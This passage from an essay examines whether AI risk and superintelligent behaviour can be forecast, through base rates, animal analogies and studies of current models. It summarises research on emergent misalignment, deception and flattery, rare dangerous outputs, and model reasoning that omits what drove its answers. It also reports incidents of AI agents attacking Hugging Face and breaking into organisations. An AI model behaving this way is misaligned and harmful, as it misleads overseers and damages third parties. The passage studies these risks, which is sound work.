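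Cowen may have meant only that any detailed story about the future is improbable. This is true, but we can infer little from it about the total probability of all the stories that end the same way. Any detailed account of how a particular man of 95 will die is improbable, yet he almost certainly won't live another twenty years. We know this from the records of many other old people, and there are no such records for superintelligence. So the total remains unknown, and we can't conclude that it is small just because each scenario is improbable.

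Alexander's remaining version is a rule that we should treat anything without proof as having no chance of happening. He compares it to doctors saying early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way. Cowen didn't endorse this rule, and he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. But Alexander is right to complain that "distant possibility" could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent, so readers can't tell what they are being asked to believe.

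It is debatable whether Cowen committed the fallacy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander reported that Cowen had replied to him, that he had responded, and that they disagreed partly about whether he had misunderstood the original essay. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI 6 Agents of Change*, summed up the exchange as "A failure to communicate". Cowen's main reason for going ahead with AI was that the calm of recent decades was ending anyway, so people might as well get something in return for the upheaval. That argument doesn't require AI to be safe. But he also wrote that he expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which he can't foresee if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology.

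### Which past cases count

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares two base rates to show how little they settle. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0 per cent. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. According to Alexander, the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk of about 100 per cent. The set of past cases used to calculate a base rate is called a reference class, and people on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

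Both classes have problems. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to notice, so we could only have observed a record of inventions that humanity survived. Those inventions also had no goals of their own. Among the species, an earlier one may sometimes have disappeared by gradually evolving into the later one rather than by being killed off. The successors were also products of natural selection, so *Homo habilis* could not choose what *Homo erectus* would want. Deutsch also mentions the extinct relatives of modern humans but draws the opposite lesson, telling Walker that they could have saved themselves if they had known a little more.

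Even if we accept both classes, neither supports a figure as extreme as 0 or 100 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. If something has happened k times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of its happening next time at

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

No disasters in a hundred inventions gives an estimated risk of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, while twelve extinctions in twelve successions gives 13/14, or about 93 per cent. Someone who gave the two classes equal weight would put the risk from AI at about 47 per cent. Someone who gave inventions nine times as much weight as new species would put it at about 10 per cent.

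The answer depends almost entirely on this weighting, and neither record contains information about how to choose it. Alexander says Cowen would need to argue for one base rate over another and hasn't done so. The same is true of anyone who relies on the extinct species. To argue for a weighting, either side would have to say which features of AI make it resemble a tool and which make it resemble a rival, and that is the detailed debate base rates were supposed to replace.

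### Cowen asks for a model

In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen also asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk is high. Neither GPT-4 nor the experts he asked could name one, and one expert immediately answered "zero". He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99, 80 or even 30 per cent, it should be possible to model the basic mechanism. He added that this did not mean the claims of high risk were wrong.

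Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that people who worry about AI had been too slow to write formal papers, and said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he didn't think a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish that the danger was a credible scientific hypothesis, which would make it a research priority whether people thought it 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely.

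Another critic listed several models by Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and David Roodman that Cowen might have overlooked. These mainly concern when powerful AI might arrive and how fast AI or the economy might grow, so they aren't what Cowen asked for.

Cowen's request for a model is a reasonable challenge to people who claim to be nearly certain, but it doesn't fit well with his essay. If no one can foresee these futures, a model that put the risk at 30 per cent would only create a more elaborate illusion of predictability, and the lack of such a model is no evidence that the risk is low. Anyone who thinks a model could settle the question must also think the outcome is at least partly predictable.

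He doesn't seem to have become more worried soon afterwards. In a podcast that May (announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen, 2023), he argued that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that was far from certain. Two years later, Cowen and Balwit wrote in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human* (2025) that AI could bring unprecedented flourishing, along with a crisis about what it means to be a person.

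### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander says that when we are totally uncertain whether a claim is true, we should give it a probability of 50 per cent. His example is the claim that bloxors are greeblic, where we have no idea what either word means. In his view, anyone who gives a different figure is relying on something besides uncertainty and ought to say what it is.

The rule has the same fault that Alexander found in counting scenarios. If every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, snivish or tomal, the rule gives each a probability of 50 per cent, so the probabilities add up to 150 per cent when they must add up to 100.

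Alexander could reply that once we know there are three options, we are no longer totally uncertain. This saves the rule but makes it useless for AI, because we always know something about AI. We know what the words mean, roughly how engineers build the systems, and that "AI kills everyone" is a more specific claim than "AI changes the world". Alexander doesn't use the rule to get his own estimate. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent and says only that he has thought about it a lot. Cowen could fairly ask for the specific case behind that judgement.

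### How far doubt should move an estimate

Neither "we can't predict it, so it's unlikely" nor "we can't predict it, so it's 50 per cent" is a good argument. But Cowen is right that people have a poor record of foreseeing what new technologies will bring, and someone who accepts this ought to trust any long argument about AI a little less. A simple formula shows what difference this makes. Suppose an argument leads someone to a probability a of catastrophe. She gives the argument a weight of r, and otherwise falls back on a figure b that she would have given without it. Her overall estimate is then

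p = ra + (1 − r)b.

A forecaster might give equal weight to her argument about AI risk and to a fallback estimate of 10 per cent. If the argument implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, her estimate falls to about 55 per cent. If it implies 20 per cent, her estimate falls only to 15 per cent. If it implies one in a thousand, her estimate rises to about 5 per cent, fifty times higher. Doubt about forecasting therefore weakens the positions of both confident pessimists and confident optimists, and makes much less difference to people who were never very sure.

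Someone whose argument pointed to a 99 per cent chance of doom would have to give that argument a weight of more than 95 per cent to remain 95 per cent sure of doom with the same fallback. That is a lot of trust to place in a multi-step argument about a kind of mind nobody has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their conclusion doesn't depend on any single argument, but they would still need to show that their arguments don't share a weak step.

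The choice of fallback also matters a great deal for people with moderate estimates. If it were one in a thousand instead of 10 per cent, the person who started at 20 per cent would end up at about 10 per cent, which is half her original figure but still a serious risk. The fallback usually comes from a comparison with something that has already happened.

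## Comparisons with mice, goldfish, chimpanzees and ants

No one has met a superintelligence, so many writers on AI argue by analogy that it would relate to humans as humans relate to some less intelligent animal. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also thought that people would understand the minds that came after the Singularity about as well as goldfish understand people.

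Vinge's comparison with rabbits illustrates a difference in power, and his comparison with goldfish illustrates a difference in understanding. Other writers compare us to ants whose nest lies in the path of a new road, to show how little the stronger side might care. Differences in power, understanding and concern often occur together, but they don't have to. A hunter understands a wild boar far better than it understands him, but the boar can still kill him. A shepherd has power over his dog and takes good care of it. So anyone who compares people to animals needs to say which difference they expect between us and an AI, and why.

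### The mouse and the trap

A person trying to catch a mouse has to predict the behavior of a less intelligent mind, while the mouse would have to predict the behavior of a more intelligent one to avoid the trap.

Predicting a less intelligent creature can take very little knowledge. Farmers were catching mice long before anyone knew what a neuron was, because they only had to know that mice like grain and tend to run along walls. A trapper can catch a mouse without knowing which night it will come or what it will do on the way.

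Predicting a more intelligent creature is much harder than predicting a less intelligent one. A mouse may learn to avoid a trap it has seen, but it can't work out that the trap is there because a health inspector is coming. If a superintelligence set out to trap us, we might be in the mouse's position. It might need only a rough idea of how people behave, and we might not recognise the trap when we saw it.

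The mousetrap example illustrates what greater ability makes possible, but it assumes the motive, since people set traps only if they want to catch mice. People also use the same knowledge of mice to keep them as pets. The example gives no reason to think an AI would want to harm anyone, so it can't replace the arguments about goals.

### How well people predict mice

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how far people can predict a mouse's behaviour from what it wants, although the study compared mice with artificial agents and didn't test forecasts. A robot chased eight thirsty mice in a six-sided arena full of obstacles. A mouse got water if it crossed the arena, but an unpleasant blast of air if the robot came within 27.5 centimetres of it.

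The researchers then built a simulation of the arena and trained an agent to play the mouse. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. The agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost a point for each blast of air.

The mice reached the water without being caught in 86 per cent of runs, and the agent reached its goal in about 80 per cent. The agent behaved quite differently from the mice, although its results alone made it look like a good model of a mouse. About 70 per cent of the mice's paths followed the walls, but none of the agent's did. The mice paused near the entrance in about 28 per cent of runs, whereas the agent always set off at once. The mice took about 14 steps on average and the agent about 7. Together, the mice visited 77 per cent of the arena, while the agent visited only 21 per cent.

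Han and colleagues made the agent more timid in two ways. They multiplied the weight of its bad experiences by 200 during training, and they penalised it for entering situations where its expected performance depended heavily on which action it chose. The new agent paused about as often as the mice and took about as many steps. The overlap between the places it visited and those the mice visited rose from 21 to 86 per cent.

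The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it measures only whether the agent and the mice had been to the same places, not how often or in what way. The researchers also made these changes to fit behaviour they had already seen in the mice, and didn't try to predict what any particular mouse would do next. Even the improved agent used the middle of the arena more than the mice did.

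The experiment does show that someone may learn little about an animal's moves from knowing its goal and how often it succeeds. The researchers knew both, and had even matched the speeds of the real animals, but they had to watch the mice to discover that mice linger at the entrance. They also let ChatGPT steer the simulated mouse for a few trials. It described itself as "moving cautiously towards the goal" and then went in with no apparent strategy, so its stated reasoning was also a poor guide to its moves.

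A superintelligence that knew only what people want might make similar mistakes about us. But it would have much more information than that, because people have published an enormous record of how they behave. It also wouldn't have to predict everything we do. The first agent's routes were a very poor model of a mouse's, but a trapper who knew only that mice keep to the walls would know where to put the trap.

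### Mice that do research

A trapped mouse doesn't know what is happening to it, but it is far from obvious that people facing an advanced AI would understand as little. Yudkowsky describes one relevant difference in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*, an essay about human reasoning rather than AI. A mouse knows about cats, holes, cheese and mousetraps, but it doesn't know that it has a brain, so it can't correct for an optical illusion. People can study the errors in their own thinking and correct for them, which Yudkowsky thinks is why people have science and mice don't.

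A reader of the essay replied that people perhaps see only some of their own flaws. But a mouse that could see even some of its flaws would be much harder to catch, because it could wonder why someone had left cheese out for it.

*Concrete Problems in Human Safety*, by Little and King, is a spoof paper supposedly written by mice at institutions that include the "Mouseachusetts Institute of Technology". The mice credit humans with more than quadrupling the supply of easily accessible food and doubling the number of warm nesting sites. But reports of mouse deaths worry them, and they propose research on how to keep human superintelligence in line with mouse values. Two of the problems they list are how to ensure that humans go on gathering food out of a desire to provide a surplus for mice, and how mice can keep control of what humans do.

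The joke is that the mice misunderstand our goals, since people never stored grain for their benefit. But the mice also warn, correctly, that a human could be highly intelligent without caring about mice, and might kill them just to stop them from interfering. They reach this conclusion through an abstract argument that no real mouse could follow, so they represent AI safety researchers much better than they represent real mice.

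### Goldfish and the sciences of mind

The economist Robin Hanson thinks abstract thought is the decisive difference between humans and these animals. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), he argued that the sciences of mind must have failed terribly if a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants. Researchers already have concepts for describing the minds of people, animals and computers, and Hanson thought they could use these to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds and work out which kinds somebody might want to build. He agreed that nobody could foresee all the details, but he expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear the further ahead we look, as it always has.

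Hanson discussed the goldfish comparison in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies by several writers, including David Brin and Damien Broderick. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly, not because we are too many rungs above them on a ladder of intelligence. In his view, a mind that can understand things abstractly and knows a lot about minds in general should be able to learn a good deal about a much more capable one. An individual can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

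In his reply in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) summarized his position by saying that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This claim is much weaker than saying that we would be like goldfish, and Hanson could accept most of it.

The novelist Ramez Naam, quoted in Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, has tried to show how much people can already say about minds far beyond their own. He imagines that our descendants have turned the whole solar system into a computer. We can say far more about that computer than a chimpanzee can about human politics. We can calculate how much computing it could do in the lifetime of its star, and we know that its messages to similar computers around other stars couldn't travel faster than light. We can also expect the different patterns of information inside it to compete, because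 even its resources would be finite.

Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethics and the future, argues that chimpanzees are a misleading comparison because humans have already gone from having no symbolic language to having one in which they can do physics, and from having no technology that builds on earlier inventions to having a great deal. Our theories of planetary motion can still be improved, but the step from no physics to some physics can't be repeated. He accepts that future AI may be more capable than us, but not that it will be as inscrutable to us as science is to a chimpanzee.

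Vinding also disputes a scale of intelligence that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, a village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. He thinks the scale makes the human range look far too narrow, because computers took more than four decades to go from beating chess novices to beating the world champion. That is good evidence that people differ a lot at chess, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent than Einstein a mind could be.

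The steps from lacking an ability to having it are real, but we notice them because we have taken them. Chimpanzees use sticks as tools and most animals use no tools at all, so a chimpanzee that could argue might say that its own species had taken the decisive step. If there is a further ability that we lack completely, we probably have no word for it. This doesn't show that such an ability exists, but we can't rule it out by listing the abilities we know about.

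Some of Vinding's evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. He stresses that the first humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn science as we do, and that the leap came later, as people built up knowledge and passed it on. Naam likewise says that people who lived before complex symbolic reasoning could not have understood our lives at all. If so, a large enough difference in accumulated knowledge might make the future unpredictable, even without a better kind of brain. An AI that made discoveries much faster than we do could leave us in the position of our Stone Age ancestors, who could have learned physics if taught but couldn't have guessed what physicists would build.

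Hanson also relies on having enough time, since he wrote that humans could understand just about anything important given enough people and enough time. But a mind that worked a million times faster than ours, like the prisoner in Vinge's essay, would do more than eleven days of human thinking every second. People might fully understand each of its plans and still be too late to stop them, as Wiener feared in 1960.

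Knowing what a superintelligence could never do may not tell us much about what it will do. For example, it couldn't send a message faster than light, but that limit is far too loose to protect anyone, since light could travel round the Earth more than seven times in a second.

Hanson, Naam and Vinding may still be right about understanding. Vinding says his argument is no reason for complacency, though he thinks the comparison with chimpanzees makes people overestimate the chance that a single AI will suddenly become far more capable than everyone else. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, Naam accepted that machines more intelligent than people are possible and that more powerful technology brings greater risks. If all three are right, we have a better chance of working out what a superintelligence might do than a goldfish has of understanding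 us, but we would still have to do that work, and the answer might be bad for us.

### What ants could ask for

Even an AI that was devoted to us might be hard to instruct if it had options that we couldn't think of. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem. Since no human can give an example of an option that no human could think of, Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, supposes that ants had once been able to make humans serve their interests, as ants understand them. He wrote seven short memoirs by people living under different arrangements:

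- In the first memoir, people build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so when the ants start dying of a disease, they don't know what to do.
- In the second, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants so that they can spear them.
- In the third, people may study the world in their spare time. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants but carry on with their usual jobs.
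- In the fourth, people may only give the ants information. They learn to tell them where food is, but they can't explain infectious disease.
- In the fifth, people may act on what they know, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug.
- In the sixth, people may change anything except the ants' own way of life. They cover other planets with laboratories devoted to keeping the ants safe.
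- In the seventh, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It decides that some of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

Several of these arrangements resemble real proposals for AI. The fourth corresponds to an AI that only answers questions, and the seventh to one that studies our behaviour to learn what we want. The anteater farms illustrate the familiar worry that an AI will find an unintended way to earn its reward. In most stories of this kind, such as the one where an AI turns everything into paperclips, people can see afterwards what went wrong, but Conitzer's ants could never understand what an anteater farm was, even if someone tried to explain it.

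Conitzer admits that the comparison has limits. Ants didn't create us, and evolution produced both species, while people are designing AI. He also assumes that the technical problem of getting an AI to follow instructions has been solved, because he wants to know what a good result would look like.

That assumption makes the comparison useful. The humans in the memoirs have far more power and understanding than the ants, but they aren't indifferent to them. Things go wrong because the ants lack the concepts to say what would help them.

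However, most of Conitzer's ants are no worse off than they would have been without humans. The fungus would have killed their colonies anyway. Conitzer thinks the ants would prefer no humans to anteater farms, but the other memoirs are mainly about missed opportunities. Permanently losing most of what people could have achieved might count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but the ants in these stories are not evidence that a superintelligence would kill us.

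Conitzer also considers the possibility that even if an AI were more intelligent than us in every way, people might always be able to catch up with enough effort and help, and so have a useful say in decisions. He doubts that we could be at all confident of this, because it requires that humans be able to learn everything important. He suggests that quantum physics may be evidence against it, since people still struggle to understand it intuitively a century after its development.

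Quantum physics is a poor example here. Physicists may not be able to picture what it describes, but they use it to make some of the most accurate predictions in science. This suggests that people can predict things they find deeply strange if they have the right mathematics. But we have no such mathematics for a superintelligence, and Conitzer is right that we might never have it.

He adds that an AI might be dangerous without understanding more than we do. A system that was merely much faster, or much better at engineering, might release an organism that killed everyone, even if it couldn't come up with a new scientific theory or keep itself running for a year. People who fear this outcome don't need to compare us to ants, because a difference in one kind of ability would be enough.

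### Butterflies and bees

Some animals do predict us successfully. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, pointed out that butterflies don't understand people but sensibly keep away from them, as they do from other large animals. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. Finney thought people might likewise predict the parts of a superintelligence's behaviour that mattered to them, even if its thoughts were far beyond their understanding.

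A butterfly doesn't know which people have nets, so it flies away from everyone, although hardly anyone would harm it. This works because the butterfly loses almost nothing when it flees needlessly. The example therefore suggests caution at least as much as calm. Fleeing also works only against dangers like those the butterfly's ancestors survived. It doesn't help if a farmer ploughs up the only meadow where its caterpillars can feed. The species that live well alongside people adapted through trial and error over many generations, and we don't see the species that failed.

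Comparing humans to a different animal can make the outlook seem much brighter. If bees in 10,000 BC could reason, some might have worried that humans would one day wipe them out. They would have been right that humans would become powerful enough to do it, but they might have overrated the danger if they didn't know about pollination, which gives people a strong reason to look after bees. Similarly, people might be useful to an AI in ways that nobody has thought of. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a weaker party, but it can also make it easier to avoid that party or work with it.

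Katja Grace similarly suggests that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful jobs in places too small for us if we could explain what we wanted and agree on terms. An AI could talk to us, so it might find us worth employing.

These possibilities are worth taking seriously, but being useful protects the weaker side only until the stronger side has a cheaper alternative. People need bees because they haven't found an affordable replacement for them. Horses could follow instructions and did a huge amount of work for people, but their numbers fell sharply in many countries once engines could do that work more cheaply. A superintelligence would presumably be better than we are at building replacements.

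Most animals have no such protection, and people mostly ignore them. How these animals fare depends on what people are doing nearby. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, although hardly anyone wants the species to disappear. Their case shows that a more capable species can do terrible damage without intending to, but not that an AI would want the land or would care as little about us as loggers do about chimpanzees. People have also created reserves for chimpanzees, and some have spent their lives protecting them.

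An argument can easily switch between animals partway through. Someone might use goldfish to show that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, mice to show that it could catch us, and ants to show that it wouldn't care. But no single comparison establishes all three, and an AI might resemble us in only one of these ways. The anonymous post *But AI is Different* complains that people who worry about AI also escape unwelcome comparisons too easily, because they can always reply that AI is different when someone points out that humans have controlled other intelligent beings before. A commenter who identified itself as an AI agent answered that anyone who says AI is relevantly similar to past cases has to defend that claim too.

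### Mouse forecasts

If we would understand a superintelligence as little as mice understand us, our forecasts of doom are no more reliable than a mouse's forecasts about humans. A mouse in one of the first granaries might have predicted that humans would exterminate its species, or that they would provide grain forever, and either prediction would have been wrong. People have killed enormous numbers of mice, but mice have also spread around the world with them.

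Bostrom made a related point in his contribution to the 1998 collection. He argued that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, because we couldn't anticipate the results of any of our actions. He thought posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish in one sense, since we may be unable to imagine what their lives would feel like. But he didn't think this would stop us from predicting a lot of what they did.

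People who expect catastrophe can reply that their forecast rests on reasoning that a mouse could not do. They argue that an agent with almost any goal can use more resources, and that people are in the way. Whether or not this argument is sound, defending the forecast this way means agreeing with Hanson that humans are not in the position of mice.

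## How well people predict today's AI systems

If Hanson is right that people can learn a lot about minds more capable than their own, they should at least be able to predict the AI systems they have already built. This is much easier than predicting a superintelligence, because developers can run today's systems thousands of times and a wrong guess rarely does much harm. But their success still depends heavily on what they try to predict.

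### Overall capability

People have done best at predicting training loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the usual pattern, in which loss falls as a power law when developers build larger models:

loss ∝ N^(−α).

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and α is a constant that developers can estimate from small models. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in the network's size would cut the remaining loss by about 21 per cent. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it. But developers can't tell from the loss which new tasks the model will be able to do.

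METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure closer to practical work. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. Between 2019 and 2025 the figure had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend from the earlier model would have correctly predicted an improvement, but only to about two and a half hours, half of what METR measured. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth, but the forecast would still have been much too low. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best model had already reached that limit.

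Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* (2026) reports predictions that a panel made in late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

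A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. So this result is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it appears from the percentages. But the Forecasting Research Institute had also found that experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) underestimated progress on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

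Knowing the subject may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result isn't only about AI.

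Cowen could cite these results as evidence that experts can't foresee even next year's technology, but the experts' errors on AI tests were mostly in one direction, and a forecaster who knew this could have corrected for it. The errors also shouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI, since people who underestimate the pace of progress will have less time to prepare than they think.

### Particular abilities and errors

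A model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks that small models couldn't do and larger ones could, and argued that nobody could have predicted these "emergent" abilities by extrapolating from small models. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time, it will almost never get credit. At 80 per cent it will get credit about 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent of the time.

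This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them harmless. Someone who wants to know when an AI will be able to carry out a cyberattack cares about the whole attack, not the AI's average success at each step. To predict the jump, she would have to know how many steps the attack takes and measure the right ones in advance.

Users have to guess whether a model will answer their next question correctly. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations of a model after seeing one of its answers. They reported in 2024 that, when the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. People expect someone who can solve a hard physics problem to manage simple arithmetic, but a language model that solves the problem may still get the arithmetic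 wrong.

Simple statistics can help people predict which questions a model will get wrong. Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long a model spent reasoning about them and found that accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. The questions that their largest model reasoned about longest tended to be ones that smaller models also reasoned about at length. An observer who understood none of the reasoning could therefore pick out a group of questions that models would often get wrong.

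In these cases people know roughly how many answers a model will get right but not which ones. This resembles Yudkowsky's chess example, except that the uncertainty comes from the model's weaknesses rather than its skill, so an unexpected answer is usually a mistake.

### Dispositions

The dispute about existential risk depends less on what an AI can do than on what it tends to do when it has a choice. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small change in training could broadly alter a model's tendencies. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples) to write insecure computer code. The model also began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

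Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested for it in twelve open models, using more than a million answers. Only two of the twelve became misaligned consistently when the researchers repeated the training, and larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In a second experiment with medical training, stopping early kept untruthfulness from spreading in 67 per cent of cases.

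Other researchers have found the effect after training on other subjects. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of questions outside those subjects. But such percentages depend on who or what judges the answers and what they count as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also notes that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways, so the rate alone is a poor basis for predicting what either will do.

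These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce tendencies nobody intended, but not the idea that those tendencies could be anything at all, which a counting argument needs. The models shifted towards recognisably bad behaviour, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The misalignment was also easy to suppress. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training a model on a small number of correct answers was enough, but cautions that other kinds of misalignment might not respond in the same way. Developers would also have to notice a fault before they could repair it.

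Predicting the fault before training would be more useful. Researchers generally describe emergent misalignment as unexpected, but people easily misremember what they expected, so a fair test needs forecasts recorded in advance. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Forecasting*, with AI systems rather than people as the forecasters. They combined 17 models, 32 sets of training examples and 16 failings, such as deception and flattery. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning the model on those examples would clearly make the failing more common, as measured by 200 multiple-choice questions.

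The main score measures how well forecasters ranked the cases. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failing increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that simply read some of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that had to predict the effects of their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

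Chen and colleagues did better by breaking the forecast into parts. One AI system inspects the training examples and reports anything corrupting in them. Another uses the report to score how strongly the examples push towards a particular failing and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour in general. A simple formula combines these scores with how often the failing usually appears and how often the model showed it before training. The method scored 0.801 on models and training examples it had not seen before, and it relied mostly on the breadth score.

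The probabilities themselves improved more modestly. Failings increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases. A forecaster who gave that figure every time would have an average squared error of about 0.172, and the new method's was 0.134, roughly a fifth lower. Removing the training examples that the method flagged often improved multiple-choice answers but did not clearly improve results in long conversations.

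The study suggests that people can make useful but imperfect forecasts about dispositions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that such forecasts would be good enough, and they would point out that the study offers no guarantee about any single model. It also covers only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and the forecasters were more capable than the models they were predicting, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable than its forecasters.

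#### Rare behaviour

A model might behave well in every test and still do something terrible in rare cases. If each conversation carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, a trial of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a million conversations would almost certainly produce at least one dangerous answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small trials. Instead of recording whether a question produces a bad answer once, they estimate the probability p that it does so. Most questions have a very low p, so nearly all the danger comes from the worst few. Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one question in n exceeds. They found that

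−log Q(n) ∝ n^(−k),

where k is a constant that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the trial.

For example, the worst question in a hundred might produce a bad answer 0.01 per cent of the time, and the worst in a thousand 0.1 per cent of the time. −log Q would then have fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst question in 10,000 will produce a bad answer about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 per cent of the time.

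Jones and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models, using trials of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about fifty, so some misses must have been very large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 questions to estimate the risk from the other 70 per cent, and found the estimates reliable.

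These forecasts are good evidence that people can learn something about behaviour they haven't yet seen. They work because the trial questions come from the same source as the later ones, and because the researchers know which behaviour they are looking for. Researchers therefore can't use the method to estimate how an AI would behave once it had gained the power to overthrow its makers.

Companies that run many tests can still be surprised. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company learned that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

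### Reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what led to the answer, so reading it doesn't always show people what a model will do or why. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models often chose A on the next question too, and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it.

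The experimenters in these studies could predict the answers fairly well because they had planted the pattern or the hint themselves. They would have done worse by relying on the model's own explanation. So people can sometimes predict what a system will do despite poor access to its reasoning, but that poor access makes it less likely that they could spot a dangerous plan just by reading what an AI writes.

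People can also study what happens inside the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that became far better than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that contained something absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

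Four grandmasters tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's choices and calculations, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. The researchers counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
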